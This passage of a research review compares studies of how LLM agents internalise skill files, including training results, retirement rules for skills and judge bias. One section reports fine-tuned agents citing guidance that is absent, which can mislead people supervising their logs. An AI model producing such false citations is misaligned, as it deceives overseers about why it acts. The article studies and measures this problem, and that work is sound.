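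Lu and colleagues also varied the skill budget on ALFWorld, using the 3B model. These runs are more informative than the comparison with other methods. Together with the untrained model's scores, they nearly fill the four cells, but with success rates instead of the step counts needed for the test.

| Skill files during training | Success without skills at test | Success with skills at test |
|---|---|---|
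| Untrained model | 17.6% | 23.8% |
| None at any stage | 78.9% | – |
| Six throughout | 72.6% | 85.9% |
| Six, then three, then none | 87.9% | 86.3% |

The model trained with a constant budget of six skill files came to depend on them. Without the files, its overall score fell by 13.3 points, and its score on tasks that involve heating something fell from 95.2% to 25.8%. The model whose skill files were removed in stages during training did slightly better without them than with them, so by the end it did not need to read them.

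It is less clear whether the model had learned the files' contents. Reinforcement learning with no skills raised success from 17.6% to 78.9%, 61 of the 70 points that the full method gained, so the skills can account for only the other nine. Even those nine are doubtful, because a slower withdrawal over five stages (six files, then four, two, one and none) reached only 71.1%, which is worse than never showing the model a skill. This is odd because Lu and colleagues argue from theory that smaller changes between stages should make training more stable. The outcome may depend on the exact schedule or vary considerably between training runs.

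But when Liu, He and colleagues later trained Qwen3.5-4B on ALFWorld, GRPO without any skills reached 92.0% in under 6 hours, while SKILL0 reached 81.0% in 19 hours. They used a different model, moved SKILL0's code to another training framework and ran each method once, so this is more a failure to reproduce SKILL0's advantage than a refutation of it. Still, an agent that had never seen a skill scored over 90% on ALFWorld, so a high score after the skills are removed is weak evidence that an agent absorbed them.

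### Rewarding success without the skill

SKILL0 uses its comparison of performance with and without skills only to decide which files to keep. Within a single update of the model, all attempts at a task have the same skills in the input, so a success that relied on a skill is rewarded as much as one that didn't. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) provides the skill in only some of the attempts at each task and gives more credit to success without it.

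Suppose three of four attempts with the skill succeed, and one of four without it. SKILLC scores each attempt against all eight, which gives every success +1. It then adds a second score that compares each attempt only with those made under the same condition. A success with the skill scores 0.58 on this measure, because success was common there, and a success without it scores 1.73. SKILLC also corrects the second scores by an amount based on the gap between the two success rates, which is 0.5 here. It subtracts this amount from attempts with the skill and adds it to those without, and the correction shrinks as the gap closes. At full strength, it changes the two successes' second scores to 0.08 and 2.23. The second score has a weight of 0.4, so the totals are about 1.03 and 1.89, and the success without the skill counts almost twice as much.

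Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way and averaged five runs. Without skills at test, it completed 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 85.9% for SKILL0, and 74.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 70.9%. (The improvements of 5.5% and 4.4% in the abstract are relative.) When they removed the pairing of attempts, success on ALFWorld fell by 3.3 points. The gains were uneven. Success rose from 55.5% to 88.9% on tasks that require placing two objects, but fell from 100% to 88.5% on the simplest tasks, which require placing one. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to a weak signal, since the model succeeds at these tasks with or without the skill, so the method may retire the skill too early.

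The results table also includes GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that never uses skills. GiGPO scored 90.8% on ALFWorld, about the same as SKILLC, and 72.8% on WebShop, slightly below SKILLC. So the contrast between attempts improved a skill-based method, but it didn't produce an agent clearly better than one trained without skills.

Lin and colleagues give an exact definition of full internalisation, which the other three papers lack. A policy has fully internalised a skill if it gives each possible action the same probability in every situation, whether or not the skill is in its input. This requires more than equal success rates, since two different ways of working can succeed equally often. But the definition refers only to the trained model, so a model that ignored the skill and learned nothing from it would also qualify.

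### Citing a guide that is not there

Training on demonstrations with the skill deleted can reward a model for citing guidance it can't see, a problem that reinforcement learning from scratch largely avoids. Liu, He and colleagues call this context misalignment. In one of their demonstrations, an agent solving a puzzle notices that a script is missing and explains that "according to the task guidance" it needs to create one. After the developer deletes the skill, that explanation no longer refers to anything, but training still rewards the model for producing it.

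They trained Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on their own successful trajectories from ALFWorld, WebShop and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the agent infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. To find the misplaced references, they used a paired audit. A judge, the model Kimi-K2.7-Code, reads the same sentence twice, once with the skill in the visible input and once without, and marks any reference to guidance that it can't find there. A sentence counts as a product of the deletion only if the judge accepts it with the skill and marks it without:

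b = A(without) × (1 − A(with))

where A is 1 for a marked sentence and 0 otherwise. The second factor excludes references that the agent had invented even while it had the skill. "I should open the container" never counts, because it is a plan. "According to the provided guide, I should open the container" counts if the guide was in the skill. By this measure, between 18.3% and 75.4% of the successful demonstrations contained at least one such reference, depending on the model and the tasks.

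An audit of this kind is expensive. For the 2,281 demonstrations that the 9B model produced on the grid puzzles, it would have cost about $1,200, so Liu, He and colleagues built a cheaper detector. One of its signals is the difference between the log-probabilities that the original model gives to the same token with and without the skill:

Δ_t = log q( y_t | with skill ) − log q( y_t | without skill )

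In a hypothetical example, if the word "guide" has a probability of 0.30 with the skill and 0.003 without it, Δ is log 100, or about 4.6. If "container" has probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25, Δ is log 2, or about 0.7. The detector uses both the average Δ over each sentence and the highest average over any four consecutive tokens, so that a short phrase such as "according to the skill" stands out in a long sentence.

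On the 4B model's puzzle demonstrations, a detector that used only these differences was right about only 4.5% of the sentences it flagged. A skill raises the probability of both the sentences that cite it and the steps it recommends. The full detector therefore also uses the model's internal representation of each sentence, which helps to tell a citation from a plan.

The same property that makes Δ a poor detector of citations makes it interesting as a measure of internalisation. Δ is a version of the instruction gap for single tokens. A tester could take the sentences in which an agent carries out the skill's steps and calculate Δ with both the original model and the fine-tuned one. If the gap closed because the steps had become more probable without the skill, rather than less probable with it, that would be fairly direct evidence that the model had internalised them. Liu, He and colleagues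 did not make this comparison, because their detector used only the original model. The comparison would measure how well each model predicts a given text, which is not quite the same as how often it would write that text itself.

### The skill kept or deleted during training

Liu, He and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each model on the same demonstrations, one with the skill in the training input and one with it deleted. They then tested both versions without the skill, giving each version one attempt at each of 274 household tasks, 500 shopping tasks and 400 puzzles. The last two columns give the percentage of test trajectories with at least one reference to absent guidance.

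| Tasks and model size | Success, untrained | Success, skill kept | Success, skill deleted | References, skill kept | References, skill deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4B | 39.4 | 76.3 | 83.9 | 1.8 | 16.1 |
| WebShop, 4B | 6.8 | 35.4 | 39.2 | 1.4 | 46.0 |
| Puzzles, 4B | 2.0 | 5.25 | 13.25 | 0 | 15.75 |
| ALFWorld, 9B | 48.2 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 2.2 | 33.9 |
| WebShop, 9B | 6.6 | 43.0 | 46.8 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
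| Puzzles, 9B | 7.0 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 0 | 37.25 |

Most of the improvement on household and shopping tasks appeared even when the skill stayed in the training input and was missing only at test. Deleting it from the training input added another 3.8 to 8.0 points, although the difference on WebShop could be chance. The deletion had a much larger effect on the model's references to a guide. A model trained with the skill in its input probably learns to cite a guide when one is present, and none is present at test. When the skill is deleted, the model learns to cite a guide whether or not one is present.

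When Liu, He and colleagues told the model that writes the demonstrations to follow the skill without mentioning it, the share of trajectories with references that lost their source rose from 38.9% to 51.9% on 1,000 household tasks. The model wrote about the prohibition itself. For example, one trajectory included the remark that the system instructions "say not to mention the skill or its contents in thinking". The developer deletes the prohibition together with the skill, so this remark also refers to text that is no longer there. The increase also appeared among the 465 tasks that the model solved under both prompts (31.6% to 41.7%), so the mix of solved tasks does not explain it.

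Excluding detector-flagged sentences from the training loss worked much better. The model still saw them as context but no longer learned to write them. References at test fell by 72.5% to 94.6%, with no clear change in task success. For the 4B models, these sentences made up at most 1.21% of the tokens that the model would otherwise have trained on. Removing a similar number of tokens at random left WebShop references at 49.4%. After 60 further updates of reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks, the uncorrected models still made references at 69% to 86% of their earlier rate, presumably because the reward did not penalize false citations when the task succeeded.

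As a further control, the 4B model attempted the same household training tasks without the skill and succeeded at 773 of them. Trained on those 773 trajectories, it completed 54.7% of the test tasks. Trained on 773 of its successes with the skill, it completed 71.5% when the skill stayed in the training input and 82.5% when it was removed. Practice on its own successes can explain about 15 points of improvement over the untrained model, and training on the guided trajectories added up to 28 more. The additional gain could come from the procedure or from the choice of tasks. A model working without help succeeds mostly at tasks it can already do, so its trajectories contain fewer hard cases. Compared with the model trained on unguided trajectories, the one trained on guided trajectories did far better on cleaning tasks (94.8% to 36.2%) but worse on heating tasks (41.0% to 53.8%).

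### What a reference to absent guidance shows

These references are good evidence that training changed the model. The untrained models made them in at most 1.5% of test trajectories, and nothing in the test input mentions a guide. Some trajectories cite a "Destination First Policy", a name that almost certainly came from the skill. For the 4B model on WebShop, training raised the share of test trajectories with such references from 0.6% to 46.0%. This gain of 45.4 points is larger than the model's 32.4-point gain in success.

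Citing a skill is poor evidence that the model follows it. An agent can name a policy and then do something else, and the judge was told to ignore whether the action was sensible. In one household task, the agent had to look at a laptop under a desk lamp. The model trained with the skill deleted went to the desk first and cited "the skills" as its reason. The corrected models also went to the desk first, but their stated reason was that a lamp was likely to be there, so the citation made no visible difference to the action.

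A reference to the skill also doesn't show that the model still needs it. The 4B model completed 83.9% of household tasks without the skill, though it cited the absent guidance in 16.1% of them, whereas the untrained model completed 67.5% with the skill in its input. But these references can mislead people who supervise the agent. Someone reading the log would look for a rule that doesn't exist, and might trust an action because it seems to follow one.

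The headline range of 12.2% to 46.0% depends on a fairly broad definition that counts bare names of strategies. When GPT-6.1 Sol relabelled the positive cases and counted only explicit claims such as "the instructions say", the range became 2.8% to 34.75%. The largest proportional drop was for the 9B model on household tasks, from 33.9% to 5.1%. The judge seems reliable. People agreed with 255 of 260 sampled positives, and they confirmed all five cases that GPT-6.1 Sol flagged among 1,245 trajectories Kimi had passed. A larger uncertainty is that Liu, He and colleagues trained each version only once.

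### Removing skill loading from users' trajectories

The agents in SkillCore learned from real work. Liu, Ai and colleagues started with the 108,514 trajectories in which a skill was loaded and chose 44,960 for closer examination. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the quality of each trajectory and how widely each skill could apply. The researchers wanted to train agents in skills that are useful in many settings, such as methods for debugging or code review. They wanted to leave a skill available for loading if it contains information a model can't work out for itself, such as an explanation of a company's private interface.

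They removed a skill only from good trajectories in which it was widely applicable and, in Claude's judgement, the agent had applied it. Checking that the agent applied the skill is better than keeping every successful trajectory, because an agent can succeed while ignoring its skill. Claude deleted the call that loaded the skill, the text it returned, remarks announcing or managing the skill's use, and later visits to its files. If a remark was mixed with other content, Claude rewrote that part. After automatic checks and a second review by Claude, 10,037 edited trajectories remained. Deleting the announcements should also remove some of the references that Liu, He and colleagues found, although the SkillCore evaluation does not measure them.

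The main test has 348 tasks involving 274 skills. Each begins with a real trajectory cut off just before the agent loaded a skill, and the model continues for up to three rounds. Liu, Ai and colleagues counted how often the model tried to load a skill, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared its continuation with that of the untrained model. A second test of 228 tasks uses skills the model can't replace, such as those for private interfaces, and records whether its next action is to load one. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B and a version of Qwen2.5-72B that already had some training as an agent.

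| Model and training | Tried to load a skill, 348 tasks | Preferred to the untrained model, 348 tasks | Loaded a skill when needed, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 16.7 | – | 50.0 |
| 8B, loading steps kept | 44.5 | 58.9 | – |
| 8B, loading steps removed | 2.6 | 82.8 | 13.2 |
| 8B, removed, with needed calls mixed in | 19.5 | 75.9 | 52.6 |
| 72B, untrained | 33.6 | – | 65.4 |
| 72B, loading steps kept | 59.5 | 35.1 | – |
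| 72B, loading steps removed | 0.9 | 62.4 | 7.0 |
| 72B, removed, with needed calls mixed in | 30.2 | 54.9 | 65.8 |

After training on the edited trajectories, the share of tasks in which the model tried to load a skill fell from 16.7% to 2.6% at 8B (58 tasks to 9) and from 33.6% to 0.9% at 72B (117 tasks to 3). These drops are far too large to come from the sample of tasks, but one would also expect them from imitation. The demonstrations had the skill-loading steps cut out and showed agents working at those points instead, so the models learned to skip loading. A model could learn to do that without learning how to debug.

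The evidence that the models learned something useful is that the judge preferred their continuations. As a control, Liu, Ai and colleagues trained a second version of each model on the same source trajectories with the loading steps left in. The control models tried to load skills much more often than the untrained ones, and the judge preferred the continuations of the models trained without the loading steps. At 72B, it preferred even the untrained model's continuations to the control model's. So training on good trajectories doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

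The comparison is somewhat unfair to the control because the test withholds the skill's text. A model that tries to load the skill uses one of its three rounds and gets no guidance, while a model that starts the task immediately has all three rounds to produce work for the judge. Some of the difference in quality may therefore come from the number of rounds each model spends working.

When the model called a tool in this test, it received the next corresponding result recorded in the original trajectory, regardless of what its own command would have returned. For example, an agent working on the slow server might check the disk and receive the memory figures that the original agent had requested. This probably favours models that behave like the original agents, and it can't show whether a check would have found the fault. The test therefore measures how promising a continuation looks rather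 than whether the agent completes the task.

The judge was also the model that had selected and edited the training trajectories, so it may have been biased towards continuations that resembled them. Its preferences matched its separate quality scores in about 98% of cases, so it was consistent, but it could still have been wrong. Liu, Ai and colleagues trained each version once, generated one continuation per task and had each continuation judged once.

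Their most interesting result for internalisation concerns skills that never appeared in the final training data. These skills accounted for 152 of the 381 task-skill pairings, and in those the judge preferred the trained 8B model 82.2% of the time, almost exactly its overall rate. The improvement also didn't grow steadily with the number of training examples for a skill. If the model had mainly memorised separate procedures, it should have done best on those with the most training examples. It may have learned habits that many procedures share, such as inspecting a file before changing it, or it may simply have become better at using tools and writing the kind of continuation that Claude prefers. Counting particular steps in the trained and untrained models' continuations could help to decide between these explanations.

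### When the model stops asking for help it needs

The same training made the models much less likely to load skills they still needed, which Liu, Ai and colleagues call over-internalisation. At 72B, the share of tasks on which the model loaded a skill fell from 65.4% to 7.0%, an even larger fall than at 8B. When the models did load a skill, it was nearly always the right one (28 of 30 calls at 8B and all 16 at 72B), so their main failure was in not loading one at all.

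To correct this, Liu, Ai and colleagues added one unedited trajectory, with its skill calls intact, for every four edited ones. The rates of needed calls returned to 52.6% and 65.8%, close to their levels before training, but the rates of unneeded calls also rose, to 19.5% and 30.2%. Subtracting a model's rate of unneeded calls from its rate of needed ones gives a measure of how well it distinguishes between the two situations, though only a rough one here because the tests differed in length. For the 8B model, the difference was 33 points before training, 11 after training on edited trajectories alone, and 33 again with the mixture. The mixture seems to have restored the model's original tendency to load skills more than it taught the model when to load them.

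The mixed 8B model and the untrained one tried to load skills about equally often, but the judge preferred the mixed model in 75.9% of tasks. The improvement in quality and the fall in skill calls are therefore separate effects, and a low rate of calls does not measure how much a model has internalised. At 72B, the judge preferred the mixed model in only 54.9% of tasks, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 60%, so it is unclear whether the larger model still had any advantage.

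The SkillCore abstract combines results from different versions. In one sentence, it reports quality gains of 54.4% and 24.8% and says that the models still load the skills they need. Those gains came from models trained without the mixture, and the 24.8% gain also required twice as much training data. The recommended version uses the mixture and is the one that preserves the needed calls. Its average score from the judge rose by 42.8% at 8B and 7.3% at 72B.

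## Telling an absorbed skill from a useless one

SKILL0 discards a skill during training when the model scores no better with it than without it. An equal score may mean that the model has absorbed the skill and no longer needs to read it, or that the model fails either way. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such rules confuse the two cases and proposed a test to separate them.

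Their results for Qwen3.6-27B show the problem. They tested the model on 844 skills, with one task for each. It got the maximum score of 1 both with and without the skill on 82 tasks, and 0 both times on 18 others. The skill gain is therefore zero for all 100 skills, although the model doesn't need the first 82 and can't do what the other 18 teach, even when given them.

Wang, Yao and colleagues have in mind public collections of skills, the largest of which hold about 100,000 entries and serve many models. A curator may want to retire a skill for one model, so that the collection stops offering it to that model. A curator who retired one of the 18 skills would be recording that the model has learned something it can't do. A researcher could make the same mistake by taking a vanishing skill gain as proof that fine-tuning worked.

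A skill often produces zero gain. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 980 programming jobs with and without a relevant skill, using four combinations of agent and model. The skill made no difference in 2,711 of the 3,920 pairs of attempts. Both attempts passed every check in 1,313 of those pairs and the same incomplete set of checks in the other 1,398. In a smaller experiment, Wang, Yao and colleagues let a search system choose the skills for 83 benchmark tasks. The agents passed with and without the skill in 6% of pairs and failed both times in 77%, so both attempts failed in more than nine in ten of the zero-gain pairs.

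### Scoring results with and without the skill

The researchers drew skills at random from a public collection. For each skill, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a task and a hidden marking scheme, usually of about ten items. The task states a goal but omits the knowledge the skill supplies, such as an exact setting or a required order of operations.

Some items would be easy even without the skill, so a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, selected those that depend on it. An item qualifies if passing it requires information that the skill states and that a competent engineer could not reliably supply without it. Suppose a skill explains that a company's servers record backup times in a different time zone from everything else. An item that requires the correct backup time would qualify, but one that only requires a report file to exist would not. The model kept 69.2% of the items.

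The unaided score U is the average share of these selected items that a model passes without the skill, and the aided score A is the same average with it. If the model passes six, seven and five of eight items in three unaided runs, U is 18/24, or 0.75. If it passes eight, seven and eight with the skill, A is 23/24, or 0.96, and the skill gain is 0.21. U measures how much of the result the model gets right, whatever steps it takes, so it is not an unprompted rate.

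Wang, Yao and colleagues call a skill internalised when A and U are both at least 0.7. They say a skill works when A is at least 0.7 and U is below 0.4. When both scores are below 0.4, they call the skill uncovered, because neither the model nor the skill supplies the ability. These definitions leave out 302 of the 844 skills, nearly all of which have at least one score between the thresholds.

Calling a skill "internalised" here is a weaker claim than saying that a model carries out the procedure because of training. The researchers did not train any of the models and have no scores from earlier versions to compare. A high U shows that a model can do without the skill, but not how it gained that ability.

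### Why the gain can't separate success from failure

Suppose a model passes one skill's task 90% of the time and another's 10% of the time, whether or not it reads the skill. The gains from reading are 0.9 − 0.9 and 0.1 − 0.1, both zero. The log ratios, log(0.9/0.9) and log(0.1/0.1), are also zero. Any measure that is zero whenever the scores with and without the skill are equal gives these two skills the same value, so a rule that uses only that measure has to retire both or keep both.

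For the 100 skills with perfect scores or zeros, retiring them all would be wrong for 18, and keeping them all would retain 82 that the model no longer needs. All 100 have the same gain, so adjusting the threshold can't improve on this. The paper's first main proposition gives a corresponding lower limit on the errors of any such rule.

The proof depends on how Wang, Yao and colleagues define an error. They count a retirement as correct when the model's true unaided score is at least 0.8, so a rule that used the true U would be right by definition. A curator who only wants shorter prompts could object that a skill that makes no difference should be removed, whatever the reason. That is a fair objection to the definition as a general guide to managing a collection. It doesn't apply when testing whether a model has learned something, because a model that fails the task has not shown that it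 has.

The gain is also less misleading when the skill nearly always leads to success. A was at least 0.7 for 75.9% of the skills and averaged about 0.95 among them. For those skills, the gain is roughly 0.95 − U, so a small gain implies a high U. The misleading gains come from the remaining quarter of the skills.

Running the same task more often doesn't solve the problem, as the second proposition shows. Suppose the model passes a task in 10% of runs with or without the skill, and a rule retires skills when the two observed pass rates differ by less than 0.10. With three runs in each condition, the rule retires the skill only if the numbers of passes are equal. The chance of that is

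0.729² + 0.243² + 0.027² + 0.001² ≈ 0.59

where the four terms cover zero, one, two and three passes. With 100 runs in each condition, the chance of wrongly retiring the skill is about 97%. More runs bring both observed rates closer to 10% and their difference closer to zero, which makes the wrong verdict more certain. A rule that requires U to be at least 0.8 would need three passes out of three, which has a chance of 0.1%, and with more runs this becomes rarer still.

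### Checking for easy tasks

A high U can also be misleading when the task doesn't need the skill. For example, if a skill describes an unusual backup system but the task only requires restarting a server, a model that knows nothing about the backup system can score 1.

Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore trust a high U only when at least one of three other models (Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) gains more than 0.1 from the skill on the same items. If one of them does better with the skill, the skill must contain something useful for the task, and a model that scores well without it probably already has that knowledge.

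Of the 1,165 tasks with usable scores, 844 (72.4%) passed the check. Among the 424 tasks with a U of at least 0.8, only 52.6% passed, so nearly half of the high scores came from tasks on which no other model clearly benefited from the skill. Between 76% and 89% of the tasks with lower scores passed. The check matters less for those, since a low score already shows that the task was not easy for the model.

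A task can fail the check without being easy. If all four models already know a skill's contents thoroughly, none will gain from reading it, and the skill gets no verdict. The check could exclude some of the best-learned skills this way, so the researchers recommend including a weaker model. A task can also pass by luck, because the check uses the largest of three gains and each of the other models had only two runs with the skill.

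A task can also pass when some of its items don't need the skill. In one task, an item required that a TypeScript file never use the catch-all type "any". The item was selected because the skill states this rule, but avoiding "any" is routine and the model always did so unaided. In the tasks that passed, all four models satisfied the same 10.0% of the selected items in every unaided run. Items like these raise U somewhat in about three skills out of ten.

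### What each rule removes

The main alternative to a rule based on U is what Wang, Yao and colleagues call the band rule, which retires a skill when its gain is within 0.10 of zero. They took it from *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes ASSAY, a system that prunes a skill collection to improve an agent's performance. ASSAY estimates each skill's effect by including random subsets of skills across 15 development tasks. Before retiring any skills, it tries to split those that help on some tasks and hurt on others.

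*Beyond Gain* applies the rule to only one task per skill, so a skill's effect cannot vary across tasks and the splitting step never runs. The comparison therefore tests the threshold, not ASSAY as a whole. But splitting would not help a skill whose tasks always fail, because the skill's effect is zero on all of them.

The table shows how many of the 844 skills each rule would retire for Qwen3.6-27B. SKILL0's condition for withdrawing a skill corresponds to the row for a gain of zero or less.

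| Rule | Internalised (271 skills) | Skill works (198) | Uncovered (73) | Skill lowers a high score (7) | Between thresholds (295) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain below 0 | 29 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 34 |
| Gain of 0 or less | 123 | 0 | 39 | 7 | 42 |
| Band rule | 166 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 27 |
| Band rule, A at least 0.7 | 166 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U at least 0.8 | 209 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The band rule removed 42 of the 73 uncovered skills, or 57.5%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 69%. With each of the other three models as the target, the rule removed 59% to 65%.

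The zero for the rule based on U follows from the definitions, since an uncovered skill has a U below 0.4 and a rule that requires 0.8 can't select it when both use the same score. For a fairer comparison, the researchers took 124 skills with two tasks each. They applied the rules to one task, determined the skill's state from the other, and then swapped the tasks. This gave 29 decisions about skills that were uncovered on the other task. The band rule retired 13 of these (45%) and the rule based on U retired 4 (14%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 to 52 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

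In the same data, a strong alternative to the rule based on U was the band rule with an added requirement that A be at least 0.7. This version retires only skills that the model handles well in both conditions, and it retired 2 of the 29 in the two-task comparison. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) had already suggested much the same condition in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, which was to remove a skill if the agent solves the task with and without it and the difference is negligible. The case against looking at the gain alone is therefore much stronger than the case for looking at U alone.

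The two rules differ mainly on skills that the model has largely learned but that still help. The rule based on U retired 49 internalised skills that the restricted band rule kept, and 39 of these still raised the score by at least 0.1. A model with a U of 0.8 and an A of 1 misses a fifth of the relevant items without the skill. A curator might reasonably keep such a skill, and a researcher should describe it as partly learned.

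Some methods use the gain from a skill only to decide when to retire it, not to show that the model has learned it. SLIM, which manages skills during reinforcement learning, retires a skill after its measured contribution stays low over repeated checks. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a skill may have become internalised, redundant or obsolete. A skill's retirement is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned it.

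### Agreement across tasks and models

A verdict about a skill should not depend much on which task the tester used. Wang, Yao and colleagues measured agreement between verdicts from different tasks with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of verdicts agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If a rule retired 30% of skills on each of two unrelated tasks, the verdicts would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.3² + 0.7²), and kappa would be 0.

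Agreement between the verdicts on each skill's two tasks, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for the rule based on U and 0.23 for the band rule (interval for the difference: 0.01 to 0.38). The band rule reached 0.47 when restricted to high aided scores. Even 0.42 is modest agreement, since the verdict based on U changed for about a quarter of skills when the task changed.

The skill gain was even less stable, with a reliability of 0.15 across tasks, compared with 0.41 for U (1 is again perfect agreement). A model that knows a subject well tends to score highly on both tasks, with and without the skill. Subtracting one score from the other cancels most of this lasting difference between skills but leaves much of the task-specific noise.

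U was much more stable when the model repeated one task, with a reliability of 0.90 for the average of three runs. This has a practical consequence for anyone with a limited budget. The researchers estimated the variance in U from the choice of task at 0.053 and from the individual run at 0.036. For n tasks with r runs each, the variance of the measurement error is

0.053/n + 0.036/(n × r)

Running one task three times gives a variance of 0.065, and running it nine times only reduces the variance to 0.057. Running three tasks once each gives 0.030. The researchers estimate that the rule misclassifies 16.1% of skills with one task run three times, 15.2% with one task run nine times, and 11.4% with three tasks run once each. A tester limited to three runs should therefore use three tasks, unless tasks take a lot of work to write. The same probably applies to counts of a procedure's steps, although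 no one has measured those variances.

Verdicts also differed between models. The rule based on U gave opposite verdicts on 14% to 23% of skills for any two of the four models, and 37% of skills got conflicting verdicts somewhere among the four. Random variation between runs explains only part of this, since resampling one model's runs changed 5% to 9% of its verdicts. Overall model strength explained just 0.4% of the variance in U, while the particular combination of skill and model explained 15%, so the stronger models don't simply know everything the weaker ones know. A tester can't assume that a result for one model holds for another, and a fine-tuned copy should count as another model.

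### What happened when the researchers deleted the skills

Wang, Yao and colleagues also tested how retiring skills affects performance in practice. They used *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which each task comes with skills meant for it. They wrote a separate test task for each of the benchmark's 200 skills and used the results to decide which skills to retire. Then they deleted those skills and had Qwen3.6-27B attempt the benchmark tasks that had included them. The analysis covered only the 59 skills whose test tasks gave no answers away and passed the check for easy tasks.

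The rule based on U retired 18 skills and the band rule retired 31; 10 skills were retired by both. The band rule here used complete passes, as ASSAY does, so a run counted only if it satisfied every item in the marking scheme. For 28 of the 31 skills, no run on the test tasks passed with or without the skill, so both pass rates were zero and the rule retired the skill. But the model partly succeeded on those tasks, with an average U of 0.555 across the 28 skills, and the skills still improved its scores.

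A fairly capable model can fail every run under an all-or-nothing score, especially when the marking scheme is long. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent items, it passes all ten in only 10.7% of runs. Across six runs, three with the skill and three without, the chance of no complete pass is 0.893⁶, or about 51%. Items in a real task are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

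Deleting the 18 skills chosen by U did not measurably reduce the average score over 81 benchmark tasks. The estimated drop was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 2.4. Deleting the band rule's 31 skills lowered the average by an estimated 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 3.1. Deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points, so the benchmark can detect the loss of useful skills, but it could not distinguish between the two rules.

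The result for U also doesn't rule out damage to particular tasks. Only 17 of the 81 tasks had used the deleted skills, so an overall drop of 2.4 points, if confined to those tasks, would mean an average drop of about 11 points on them. The argument for using U therefore rests on which skills it selects and how often its verdicts agree across tasks, not on better performance after deletion.

### The judge and the synthetic tasks

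Qwen3.6-27B was both the main model under test and the judge that marked every run, so the marks may be biased toward its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this bias on a benchmark where a program can verify each item. Some judges were about 30% to 50% more likely to pass a failed item in their own output than in an unrelated model's, though the estimates for most judges were uncertain. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own medical answers.

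To check whether Qwen favoured its own work, Wang, Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash mark 444 of the unaided runs again. The average scores differed by only 0.009, and the two judges agreed on whether to retire the skill in 91.4% of cases. The 38 disagreements split 20 to 18, so there is little sign of favouritism. However, DeepSeek had written the tasks and marking schemes, so it was not a fully independent judge. The check also doesn't show whether Qwen marked all four models by the same standard, which matters for comparing them because two of the others belong to its own family.

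Leniency seems a bigger problem than favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5 re-marked 99 items near the threshold and found that 9% of the full marks it could decide on lacked support in the evidence, or 15% if partly met criteria count as failures. The researchers estimate that such marks raise U by about 0.1 near the threshold, so a measured 0.8 may really be 0.7. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) reports the difference between runs with and without a skill. A lenient judge raises both scores, so the subtraction cancels much of the error, all of which remains in U.

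The tasks have their own biases. The researchers discarded 859 of the 3,000 initial skills because their tasks were too easy for Qwen3.6-27B, which removed many skills that the model had probably internalised. Correcting for this lowered the estimated share of uncovered skills from 8.6% to 7.0%, and the band rule still removed 57.2% of them. Scores from pairs of tasks for the same skill correlated at 0.549 when DeepSeek wrote the tasks in one session, but at 0.285 when it wrote them in different sessions. So U partly reflects how a language model turned a skill into a task, and it may not predict performance on users' actual requests.

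### Capability without the prescribed steps

U is calculated from marks for completing the task, so a model can score highly without following the skill's procedure. Shaposhnikov and colleagues scored completion and adherence separately on about 1,000 tasks drawn from 500 skills. Without the skills, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.3 out of 100 for reaching the goal but only 59.8 for working the way the skill prescribes. With the skills, it scored 97.5 and 88.0. A model can therefore be nearly as successful without a skill while working quite differently. The adherence score covers naming rules and software choices as well as required steps, so it doesn't measure only whether the model followed the steps.

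Wang, Yao and colleagues excluded a travel-planning task to keep that difference out of their benchmark results. The task's test checked the agent's record of actions for particular functions from the skill, so an agent that met 10 of the 11 requirements without using those functions scored zero. Excluding the task makes sense for a curator who cares about the result, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model learned a procedure would need a test more like the excluded one.

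*SkillCoach* (2026) describes a judge for that purpose. It marks each key step of a skill as completed, partial or missing, using only visible evidence from the trajectory, and gives no credit for mentioning the skill's name. If runs without the skill were marked this way before and after fine-tuning, the difference would be the training gain for each step. U could then separately measure whether the model reached the right result.

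The effect of training also needs its own evidence. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in a near-zero gain and introduces TrackRL, which measures both a skill's gain and the model's success rate without it during training. TrackRL randomly withholds each skill from some attempts at a task. It retires a skill for a whole task only if the skill's estimated gain is zero or negative and the model's success rate without it is reliably high.

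In one example, TrackRL retired a skill after 39 training steps, when the estimated success rate without it had risen from 0.5 to 0.97. But TrackRL assigns every new skill a starting value of 0.5 before it has any data, so the model may have succeeded without this skill from the first attempt. The skill's estimated gain stayed at zero throughout, so there is no sign that the model learned anything from it.

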